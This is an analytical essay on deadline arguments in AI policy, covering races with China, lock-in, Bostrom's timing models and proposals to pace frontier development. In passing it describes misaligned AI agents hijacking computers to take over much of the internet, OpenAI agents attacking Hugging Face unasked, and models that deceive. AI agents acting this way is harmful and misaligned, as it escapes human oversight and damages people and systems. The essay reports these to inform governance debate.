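# Do Claimed Technological Deadlines Justify Committing Society to One Path of Development?

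## What a deadline argument claims

A deadline argument holds that because something will happen by a certain time, society must adopt a particular course now. People have argued this way about weapons, medicines, energy and the climate, and now do so about artificial intelligence (AI). A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models, called frontier AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that another year or two of progress at the present rate would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Others speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, or of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach any such level.

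Politicians, executives and campaigners have drawn conflicting conclusions from these forecasts: that AI development should speed up, slow down or stop. Some argue that the companies building AI should decide its pace and direction because any alternative would take too long. Whether a predicted date can justify this depends on the argument's other assumptions.

### Four premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

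1. An event will occur by time T.
2. Being unready for it at T would be very costly.
3. Path X would make society ready in time, and other paths would not.
4. Committing to X costs less than being unready.

Therefore society should commit to X now.

President Donald Trump gave a very short version of the argument in September 2026, when he told reporters that the United States leads China in AI and should keep its lead because "whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). Suppose somebody knew for certain that, without a change of American policy, a Chinese laboratory would build AGI first, in March 2029. That would settle only premise 1. How bad second place would be depends on whether a lead in AI turns into lasting military and economic power. Amodei thinks it does, and that a country three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second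 World War marines, but a person could accept the date and reject this claim. Premise 3 requires comparing companies left to themselves with other arrangements, such as companies under licence or a public project. Premise 4 requires an estimate of the commitment's downsides, including the difficulty of reversing it if it turns out to be a mistake.

Some rough notation shows how little of the work the forecast does. Let *p* be the probability that the event happens by T, and *L* the loss from being unready. Let *x* be the chance of being ready under path X, *y* the chance under the best alternative, and *C* the extra cost of committing to X. Then X is worth choosing when

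*p* × (*x* − *y*) × *L* > *C*.

A better forecast changes *p*, which cannot exceed 1. Suppose the loss is 100, X gives a 60% chance of being ready, and the best alternative gives 50%. Choosing X is worth 5 if the event has even odds and 10 if it is certain. If the alternative gives only a 20% chance, X is worth 20 at even odds. If the two paths do equally well, X is worth nothing, however certain the date. Premise 4 also compares the cost of commitment with the whole loss, but X only improves the odds of avoiding that loss. The fair comparison is with the part of the loss that X can be expected to avert.

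People who accept the same danger for the sake of argument can therefore still disagree about what to do. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the laboratories in September 2026 that if their unreleased models frightened them, they should slow down and stop asking for permission, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Amodei responded to the same danger by calling for coordination across companies and governments, because one company slowing down would not be enough. This disagreement is about premise 3, and no AI timeline can settle it.

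### Four kinds of deadline

The word "deadline" covers several different claims about time, and they put strain on different premises.

A rival deadline is the date by which people expect a competitor to gain a decisive capability. Trump assumed one in his remark about China, as did the physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build it first. The argument concerns relative position, so it depends heavily on premise 2. The lead must be decisive, and a lead that the loser can make up in a year or two may not be.

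A danger deadline is the date by which people expect a technology to become able to cause catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei put this date six to twelve months away. He feared that by then a swarm of misaligned AI agents (programs that act on their own, here pursuing goals nobody gave them) could take over much of the internet by hijacking its computers.

*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how an older example arose in climate politics. Governments had agreed to prevent "dangerous" climate change. Researchers and officials turned that aim into a temperature limit, then into a budget of carbon dioxide, and finally into time remaining. In October 2018 the United Nations' climate science panel concluded that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate.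 Newspapers took the early end of that range and reported that the world had "12 years" left.

Asayama and colleagues do not dispute that climate change is serious, but they object to the later premises. They argue that the harm is more likely to arrive slowly and unevenly than to begin suddenly in 2030, so missing the date by a year is not the disaster that the word "deadline" suggests. They also warn that others can use the same emergency and date to argue for a different X that the people who declared it never had in mind, such as solar geoengineering (cooling the planet artificially without cutting emissions) or more authoritarian government.

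The climate deadline depends on emissions, so cutting them delays it. Many AI timelines are also conditional. Amodei's "year or two" holds if current trends in computing power and ability continue. Those trends depend on what companies choose to build, so a path chosen to be ready by T may bring T closer.

The loss from delay works differently, because it has no single date. It is the sum of the benefits, including lives saved, that people miss for each year a technology comes later. Amodei expects AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his own father died of a disease that medicine learned to cure a few years afterwards. Drug approval is the familiar case outside AI. Amodei says a drug candidate usually takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory process, and a patient whom a good drug would have saved may die in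 the sixth year. The process also screens out drugs that do not work or do harm, so the benefits of that screening must be subtracted from the loss. Because the loss accumulates continuously, this argument favours going faster at every moment. It gives no special reason to commit today, unless doing so would speed up development in later years.

Finally, a policy window is the period in which rules can still shape a technology before it is too entrenched to change. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, makes this argument about AI in *The closing window for AI governance*. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to pass. Meanwhile, according to estimates the centre takes from the research group Epoch AI, the computing power used to train models was growing four- to fivefold a year, and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year. The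 centre multiplies these into a gain of 12 to 15 times a year. Even the lower rate compounds to a factor of more than 1,700 over three years, though that figure measures inputs to AI and is a poor guide to how fast society feels the effects. Railways are a simpler example because, as the economic history article *Path Dependence* explains, a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it. A country can choose a gauge cheaply while it has few lines, but each new connection makes changing the gauge more expensive.

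Amodei's two essays contain all four kinds, and most advocates likewise rely on more than one. His "window of opportunity" differs slightly from the centre's. He means that visible risks and public anger have made politicians unusually willing to act. That willingness can fade while the technology is still easy to change, and it can return after an accident, when change has become difficult.

### The industry-led path

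In the arguments that matter most here, X is the industry-led path, on which private companies mainly set the pace and direction of development, with public support and mostly voluntary limits. Four decisions define this path: how fast to advance (pace), what to build the technology for (purpose), where the money comes from and on what terms (funding), and which tests or precautions can hold a product back (safeguards). On a purely industry-led path, companies and their investors make all four.

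No large country has quite that arrangement, and the United States in 2026 is a mixed case. In June, Trump signed an order that let companies choose whether the government reviews their new models, The Straits Times reports. In the same month, his administration banned two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks, using export control law because Congress had passed no law on AI safety. It also asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release the model in stages, as Axios reported in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Companies still chose the pace, the purpose and the funding. They also made the initial decisions about safeguards, though on that occasion the White House made the final one.

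Amodei has proposed making this a regular practice. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Companies would lose some of their control over one of the four decisions, and the other three would stay roughly as they are.

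The point matters for premise 3. Showing that a government laboratory would be too slow rules out only one alternative to the industry-led path. Mandatory testing, public funding with conditions, and legal limits on pace remain, and each needs to be compared with that path separately.

### Commitment and lock-in

In premise 4, a commitment is a choice of path that is hard or impossible to reverse. Lock-in is one way a choice becomes a commitment without anyone intending it. An early choice persists because investment, skills and rules have grown around it, even if a better option exists.

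The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of how this happens. His working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and no driver prefers either side of the road. Each driver is better off on the side most others use. If a majority happens to form early on one side, perhaps because of where a traffic light stands, everyone ends up driving on that side, which may not be the better one.

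Arthur then replaces the road with two technologies, A and B, that show increasing returns, meaning that each adopter makes a technology more valuable to the next. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. For illustration, say a buyer who prefers A values it at 10 and B at 8, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. While the two are close, all buyers choose their favourite. But if chance puts B more than 20 adopters ahead, the value added by its extra adopters exceeds A's two-point advantage, even for buyers who prefer A. From then on everybody buys B, and its lead can only grow. A subsidy to persuade a buyer who prefers A to choose it would have to exceed 1 when B leads by 30, and 8 when B leads by 100.

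Because of that rising price, Arthur concluded in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that ordinary taxes and subsidies may fail to shift an economy from such a path. He added that buyers' expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse. A widely believed deadline argument might have this effect by itself. If investors and engineers expect the industry-led path to win, they join it and make it harder to leave.

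However, persistence alone does not prove a mistake. FindLaw's reference article on path dependence reserves "lock-in" for being stuck with something inferior when people know of a better option and could switch without high costs. By that standard, nobody can yet say that AI development has locked in, because nobody has shown which other path is better. The looser definition is more useful for decisions about the future, because a better option may turn up after switching has become expensive.

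Some parts of a development path are harder to reverse than others. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, summarises the features that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, listed for technologies that are hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A giant data centre has all four. A model that runs only on its maker's own servers has far fewer, as the two-week ban on Anthropic's models showed. Once a maker has published a model's parameters for anyone to download, the model cannot be withdrawn.

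### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge is better known for describing a problem with every attempt to choose a path early. In a technology's first years, society could control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, he wrote in his 1980 book, as quoted by Genus and Stirling, "control has become costly and slow." Part of the reason, according to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is that by then people and institutions have arranged their affairs around the technology, and those with an interest in its continuing resist effective control.

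Policy-window arguments rest on the later half of the dilemma. The earlier half counts against them, since a rule written before anyone understands the technology may be wrong. The Centre for Future Generations complains that the AI Act took too long, but it also accepts that Europe's efforts risk being premature and could lock institutions into a course that does not fit how AI develops. Amodei cites the dilemma to explain his change of position. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so Anthropic settled on asking that companies disclose their safety tests. By June 2026, he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules.

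Two less famous parts of Collingridge's work, which Genus and Stirling recover, bear even more directly on deadlines. He called the first the hedging circle. Energy planners forecast generous growth in demand and build power stations just in case. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks sound. The planners had considered the consequences of building too little far more carefully than those of building too much. A deadline argument for speed can follow the same course, in which fear of being late attracts funding, the funding speeds up development, and the early date then seems to have been right. The second is his view that competition, which people usually expect to widen choice, could narrow it once rivals share one picture of the future and compete only to reach it first. He advised keeping several technical options open, and economists call the expected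 gain from doing so option value.

### From 2017 to September 2026

In July 2017, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, asked laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems for at least six months, but they did not. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to speed up American AI and reduce federal scrutiny of it. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories asked Washington to help create international tools for slowing development if AI began to move beyond human control, as Axios reported in *AI's manifesto war* (2026). On September 12, Amodei called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of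 Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Trump rejected it the next day, while the California congressman Ro Khanna wanted to go further and pause all work on self-improving AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. The Straits Times reported that week that China's government had also ruled out a slowdown.

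## The case for speed under company leadership

Two weeks after he rejected the slowdown, Trump again said the United States was far ahead of China in AI and should not cooperate with it. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He also thinks winning would itself help deal with the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). More careful defenders of the rival deadline have tried to explain why coming second in AI would be so much worse than coming second in cars or aircraft. A separate argument for speed is based on the losses from delay and doesn't depend on competition with China.

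### Why a short lead might last

A carmaker whose competitor brings out a better engine can usually copy it within a few years. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a possible exception, which he called a decisive strategic advantage. A project has one when its lead in technology and other resources is large enough for it to dominate the world completely. The usual route to such an advantage has five steps:

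1. A laboratory builds AI that can do the work of its own researchers.
2. The laboratory runs many copies, which build more capable AI, which then does the same. This is recursive self-improvement.
3. A short lead in time becomes a long lead in ability. Suppose research at the leading laboratory becomes ten times faster, and a rival reaches the same point six months later. By then the leader has made five years' worth of progress at the old speed.
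4. The leader, or its government, turns that ability into weapons, cyberattacks or economic output.
5. It uses this power to stop the rival from catching up, by force, by sabotage or by offering terms that the rival cannot refuse.

People often leave out step 5. If the rival's research also becomes ten times faster, in six months the rival will have whatever the leader has today. The rival stays six months behind, which may be very uncomfortable, but the leader's advantage becomes permanent only if the leader does something drastic in those six months.

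The best-known statement of the whole argument is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He thought that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and that automated researchers could then compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. To support step 4, he cited the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 or 30 years destroyed a large Iraqi army with few losses of its own. He argued that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be equally decisive.

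That October, Amodei proposed a gentler version of step 5 in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his "entente" strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly and deny its adversaries the same hardware. It would use AI to gain military superiority, then offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that joined it. The holdouts would eventually find it better to accept the offer than to compete.

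In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, Amodei explained how this fits with his worries about safety. He said that if the two countries are level, neither can stop without falling behind, but if the United States is two years ahead, it can perhaps use six months of that lead to make its systems safe. He called the claim that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct", and he wanted export controls on chips because they widen the lead without using up time for caution. He added that the plan might be futile. If a lead is valuable because it allows time for safety work, it is an odd basis for refusing ever to slow down.

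Some politicians make a smaller claim that does not depend on recursive self-improvement. *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website, reports one example. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in June 2026 that even a six-day lead matters. A country with that lead can use a new model to find and fix holes in its own software, while a country that is behind may have those holes exploited first. Mast's mechanism is believable, but the danger returns with every new model, so no country can win this race permanently.

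### What officials mean by winning

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has used the most dramatic language. In April 2026 he said, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over," and put the American lead at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans* (2026). He also spoke of "a year, maybe 18 months", but that was his estimate of when AI would begin to shape daily life much more broadly, not of when the race would end.

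Six weeks later, Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially", IANS reported in *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. He may have had new information or been measuring something else, but he drew the same conclusion from a wide lead as he had from a narrow one. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that in May he called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and said it was the reason Beijing would discuss safeguards at all. On this view, the lead gives the United States bargaining power, which it would use by reaching an agreement.

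*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration's main policy document, describes a different prize. In it, three of Trump's advisers wrote that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They wanted allies to build on American chips, models and applications. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and one of the three, said in *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the aim was for the world to keep running "on American technology". David Sacks, another of the three, openly doubted the five steps above, writing on X in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong, since the leading models were close in ability and none was pulling away.

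This is a race for adoption, and it can be urgent even if AGI is decades away. If AI shows the increasing returns that Arthur described, early sales are worth more than late ones. For example, a foreign ministry that has trained its staff on one company's system and bought the matching chips would be reluctant to switch.

Guarding the best models closely makes sense for somebody who expects a decisive strategic advantage, but it conflicts with the goal of wide adoption, which favours selling them to nearly everyone. The Action Plan includes elements of both approaches, with exports to allies and encouragement for freely downloadable models alongside tighter controls on chips for rivals. It also says that the main obstacle to using AI's full potential is not necessarily a shortage of models but slow adoption in large organisations, especially in fields such as health care. It attributes this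 to distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk. If that is right, the case for speed is weaker, because building the next model a few months sooner would do little to win the race for adoption, and some well-designed safety standards might do more.

### From a race to private companies

Even if the race is real and the prize is large, defenders of company leadership still have to show why companies should lead. They begin by arguing that companies have the means. The Action Plan tells the federal government to create conditions in which "private-sector-led innovation can flourish", and to identify and remove rules that hinder it. It quotes Vice President JD Vance, who told a Paris summit in February 2025 that onerous regulation would unfairly benefit established firms and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. The point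 about established firms deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a large company can afford a compliance department and a start-up with 12 employees often can't.

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, makes the fullest case based on companies' capacity in the January AI strategy of the Department of War (2026). He attributes the pace of military AI to commercial innovation and plans to draw on the "hundreds of billions" that private investors are putting into the sector. He wants the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He also prefers competition between small teams to central planning, because nobody can predict which approach will work. A government laboratory that started today would have to hire the same scarce researchers, buy the same scarce chips and correctly guess which approach will work.

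In the memorandum, Hegseth tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the work of making AI pursue the goals that people intend. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth lists testing as a possible blocker, and in a speech that month he said the department would treat such barriers as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. An army that deploys a tool two years after its enemy may well lose people because of the delay. But the memorandum has no estimate of either risk, so its central comparison is more an instruction to subordinates than a finding.

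Trump has applied the same reasoning to very light rules. He postponed one order because, he said, he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Less than two weeks later, he signed a similar order on voluntary reviews of new models. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on October 2 that the leaders of six large American technology companies had signed another voluntary accord.

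The facts about talent, chips and capital support the conclusion that private companies will have to do most of the building. But building a technology is different from deciding its pace and safeguards. Private firms build airliners, but the aircraft can't carry passengers until a public authority certifies them. The Action Plan goes further than the facts require when it leaves the decision to release a model's parameters "fundamentally up to the developer". It also gives the government substantial work, including evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, research into how models work, and faster permits for data centres and power.

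Other people who accept the race propose different arrangements. Upadhyaya (2026), in *AI: Why We Can't Stop (but Must Steer)*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, agrees that AI development cannot be stopped, because the incentives are too strong and America's adversaries will not slow down. But she wants the United States and India to define capability levels above which a model must undergo rigorous safety testing, with limits on its use in especially sensitive areas. She rejects nationalisation and wants to protect models that anyone can download. She argues that AI agents already justify acting early, regardless of when AGI arrives.

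Aschenbrenner went much further. He thought it absurd to expect a start-up to handle superintelligence, and he predicted that the American government would take charge of a national project by 2027 or 2028, with the companies working inside it. In his view, a shorter deadline strengthened the case for state control. Amodei told ChinaTalk that American companies, unlike countries, are all subject to the same law, so a rule that applies to all of them need not put any one behind its domestic competitors.

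The remaining claim is that rules cause delays, but officials rarely distinguish between rules that delay a model's release and rules that stop training. If a government tests a finished model for two weeks before its release, the company's researchers can work on the next model during that time. A rule that stops training for six months is more serious, particularly if Bessent's April estimate of the lead was right.

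Sacks advised companies to slow down without asking permission and warned that they could be legally liable if their products cause a serious cyberattack. The companies reply that they need an antitrust exemption before they can coordinate, as the Greek news site Reporter.gr explained in *Κόντρα στο ρεύμα ο Τραμπ*. So even a voluntary slowdown may need the government's help, and a government that withholds that help influences the pace of development.

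### The cost of delay

The other argument for speed would apply even in a world with one country and one laboratory. Bostrom's 2014 book, as summarised in a reading group's notes, *Superintelligence 27*, already made the core point that concern for people alive now favours speed, because they are at risk of dying within the century and advanced technology might save them. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder was surprised to find how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

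*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) develops the argument at length. Bostrom objects to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without treatment. The patient can also wait for a better surgeon, but may die first.

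Bostrom begins by considering only the interests of people who already exist, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. He also leaves aside more exotic possibilities, such as the moral status of digital minds.

His simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when

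(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. Most of the work in this result is done by the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%. Nor does Bostrom recommend a 97% risk. The figure marks the point at which two bad options give the same average, on the assumption that nobody can wait for a third.

His next model allows waiting. People die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year before launch, which matches the 40 years of remaining life. Meanwhile safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year. Let *P* be the current risk, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ the death rate before launch and *m*₁ the tiny death rate afterwards. Setting the slope of Bostrom's formula for expected life-years to zero shows that waiting is worthwhile as long as

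*r* × *P* > *m*₀ × (1 − *P*) − *m*₁.

The left side is the reduction in risk from waiting a little longer. The right side is roughly the share of people who would die while waiting and so miss a launch that would have succeeded. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting lowers it at a rate of about 2.1 percentage points a year, against a loss of about 1.9 points from deaths, so a short wait is just worthwhile. If the risk starts at 50%, the reduction is 5.3 points against a loss of 1.2, and the best wait is more than nine years.

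| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

These are Bostrom's best waiting times in the basic version. Waiting is pointless if safety research achieves nothing, and the best wait can be short if research is very fast. Waits are longest when progress is between these extremes. The best wait also depends on the other assumptions. In the case with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, it grows from eight months to 2.6 years if people discount future years by 3% annually. It disappears if life after superintelligence is also twice as good, and returns to 1.1 years if people are somewhat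 averse to gambling with their lives.

### Why Bostrom would pause late

Nobody can launch AGI today, and safety research may not advance at a constant rate. Bostrom therefore divides the future into a period before AGI is available and a period in which developers have it but have not yet deployed it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the second period begins, because researchers can then examine the real system and use it in their work. In his main scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, then 25% a year for the next year, and slowly after that.

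Given those rates, a short pause at that point is usually best in Bostrom's model. If AGI were available now with a 20% risk of catastrophe, the best wait would be 1.3 years. It would be under four months with a 5% risk and 6.3 years with an 80% risk. If the decision-maker can also speed up the period before AGI, the best plan is often to reach AGI as fast as possible and then pause.

The recommendation depends heavily on the burst of progress at the end, which Bostrom assumes but doesn't measure. His guess is reasonable, since engineers learn more from a real aeroplane than from drawings of one. But if most of the useful work has to happen before the dangerous system exists, hurrying through the earlier period would leave that work undone.

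Bostrom also models safety tests that a risky system tends to fail. The best plan then has no fixed launch date, and the developer keeps working until the test results look good enough. This helps only if whoever decides is willing to stop a launch over a bad result.

### A break-even sum

A much simpler calculation gives a feel for the stakes. About 60 million people die each year, out of a population of about 8 billion. Make the most generous assumption possible for speed, which is that AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay then costs 60 million lives. Extinction would cost 8 billion, so a delay that lowers the probability of extinction by *d* saves 8 billion × *d* lives on average. The two are equal when

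*d* = 60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0075.

Counting only people alive today, a year's delay therefore saves as many lives in expectation as it loses if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.25%. On this calculation, people should favour the delay only if they think a year of safety work would reduce the risk by more than that.

The calculation leaves a lot out. If AI would eventually prevent only a tenth of deaths, the break-even figure drops to 0.075 points. A gradual rollout matters less than one might expect, because a year's delay moves the whole rollout back by a year. Counting each death equally assumes that AI would rejuvenate the old. Without rejuvenation, a typical person who dies this year loses far fewer years of life than a child would lose in a catastrophe. And if the launch might fail anyway, delay causes fewer additional deaths, because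 some of those 60 million would have died in the failure.

Other omitted factors favour speed. Illness and poverty are bad even when they don't kill, and each year without advanced AI leaves people exposed to wars and pandemics that it might have helped prevent. Bostrom thinks the approach of AGI could itself make the world more dangerous, for instance by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, and this added danger would shorten the ideal pause.

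The sum also shows a weakness in Bostrom's model, which uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, more than three times the current rate. He chose it because a constant rate at that level gives the right average lifespan, but real deaths are concentrated in old age and most people alive today are fairly young. A delay of a few years should be judged by how many people die in those years. Replacing 2.5% with 0.75% lengthens the eight-month wait in his table to about 11 years. The right answer is probably a little lower, because the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages, but it is close to a decade. His conclusion that the best delays are mostly modest depends more on his choice of death rate than on anything he assumes about AI.

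### Objections to the argument from lives

Superintelligence may not be the only way to save these people. Bostrom accepts that if ordinary medicine or much weaker AI could slow ageing, people could wait longer for superintelligence. He finds that if AGI were available now with a 50% risk, a collapse in the death rate would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. With an 80% risk, the best pause would lengthen from 6.3 years to 18. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. In comments on the forum version of his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he replied that longevity research has been slow so far. He hopes that AI could speed it up, and takes this as another reason to pause late, if at all.

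A harder objection is that the extra years may not go to everyone. Bostrom's averages cover the whole world, as if everyone got the treatment. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 176 years, and any risk below about 77% would still be acceptable under the simplest model. Nine people in ten would bear that risk without gaining any years. One commenter on the forum version feared a worse outcome, in which the powerful would align AI to themselves and rule everyone else permanently. Another answered that machines which outperform people at everything remove the economic motive for servitude. That is only partly reassuring, because rulers have also mistreated people for reasons other than profit.

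Bostrom considers inequality and thinks it mostly strengthens his case. He argues that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a gamble and less time to wait for better odds, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should move faster. This is the most humane form of the case for acceleration, and a healthy 30-year-old who wants to wait 20 years ought to take it seriously. But it assumes that a cure would reach poor patients in poor countries soon after it was discovered.

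Many critics' main objection is that Bostrom ignores future generations. If extinction would also prevent the lives of another 72 billion people, and those lives count equally, the break-even figure falls from 0.75 points to 0.075. One forum commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Another pointed out that people now alive want more than extra years, and that many want their children to thrive and the world not to end. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls accelerating AI in present circumstances abhorrent.

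Bostrom answers that he was analysing one component of ethics and would not endorse it as the whole. He adds that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who may live millennia from now, and that people who worry about their grandchildren can also worry about their parents. These replies justify writing the paper but not using its results as policy, and Bostrom states that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

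### Whether saving lives requires company leadership

Bostrom's equations describe a single decision-maker choosing a date. They don't refer to companies, and he expressly leaves aside who builds superintelligence and how. A public laboratory, a licensed industry or an international project could in principle follow the same schedule. His model supports the industry-led path only if one also assumes that companies would reach AGI sooner than anyone else and would pause when the time came.

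The paper does give company leadership some indirect support by listing many ways a pause could go wrong. A government might impose rules that produce paperwork and no safety. It might exempt its own military, so that development moved into secret programmes. A temporary ban could become permanent, or cheaper computing power could accumulate during a pause and cause a dangerous jump when it ended. Bostrom therefore finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause by itself and use up some of its lead. Such a pause requires no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up.

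Bostrom recommends a pause of 1.3 years in several of his scenarios, but Bessent's April estimate put the American lead at three to six months. A company that paused alone would lose its lead well before the pause ended. Bostrom recognises this problem and suggests that the United States and China might both suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest data centres were idle, though companies cannot arrange that by themselves.

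The rival deadline and the harm of delay support the same policy only until AGI is nearly ready, but people who want speed often use them together as though they always did. Once AGI is nearly ready, a pause is usually best in Bostrom's model, while the race argument favors deployment before the rival catches up. Whoever is in charge then also has personal interests. Bostrom notes that some people may want AGI sooner for glory, profit or influence, and that the best date for an old person is earlier than for a young one. Binder likewise concluded that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be right for humanity.

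## The case for slowing down or stopping before the same deadline

People who want AI to develop more slowly mostly rely on the same forecasts as people who want it to develop faster. Aschenbrenner thought AGI could well arrive by 2027 and concluded that America had to build it first. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in November 2026 that AI could accelerate its own development as soon as 2027. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that he concluded developers should agree on limits and not cross them until they can monitor their models better. Since both men accept a short timeline, it isn't a reason to prefer one's conclusion over the other's.

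Supporters of slowing or stopping AI development also disagree, mainly about who should be in charge. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI want companies to lead, with some help from the law. Others want the American government to stop development and bargain with China, or want a treaty that could ban superintelligence for decades.

### From safety tests to a slower pace

In June 2026, Amodei wanted regulators to treat frontier models like airliners, but he was not yet asking anyone to slow down. No regulator limits how quickly a manufacturer may design its next airliner. He thought the most powerful models might soon be more like nuclear material than aircraft and would then need tougher rules, but he didn't want to call for those rules too early.

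By September, Amodei thought the situation had changed. AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. OpenAI's AI agents had also attacked another company, Hugging Face, that summer without being asked. He took this as a warning to the whole industry, since milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

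He still thinks the six-month pause that campaigners requested in 2023 made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares this to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. Bostrom's case for pausing late also rests on researchers having more to study in later models.

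That is a good argument about experiments, but officials don't need a capable model to write laws, train inspectors or work out how to verify an agreement. Amodei himself counts time for public debate among the benefits of slowing down now, and a pause in 2023 would have allowed for that too. Perhaps politicians would have wasted the time, because most of them then saw AI as another consumer app. But waiting until models are worth studying also means starting when they are nearly dangerous. Amodei's September warning about a swarm of agents put the danger between March and September 2027, and the next Congress first meets in January, about two months before that period begins.

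His September plan had three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify it. The steps need not come in that order. On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added five principles for American law:

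1. Companies assess a model's risks whenever they begin training it or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Frontier models face the mandatory tests he proposed in June, and the government can now block training and internal use as well as release.
3. Outside evaluators get roughly the access that employees have.
4. Companies wait before using a new model to build a more capable one.
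5. Companies may not train or deploy models above certain levels of ability until their safety and security have improved to match.

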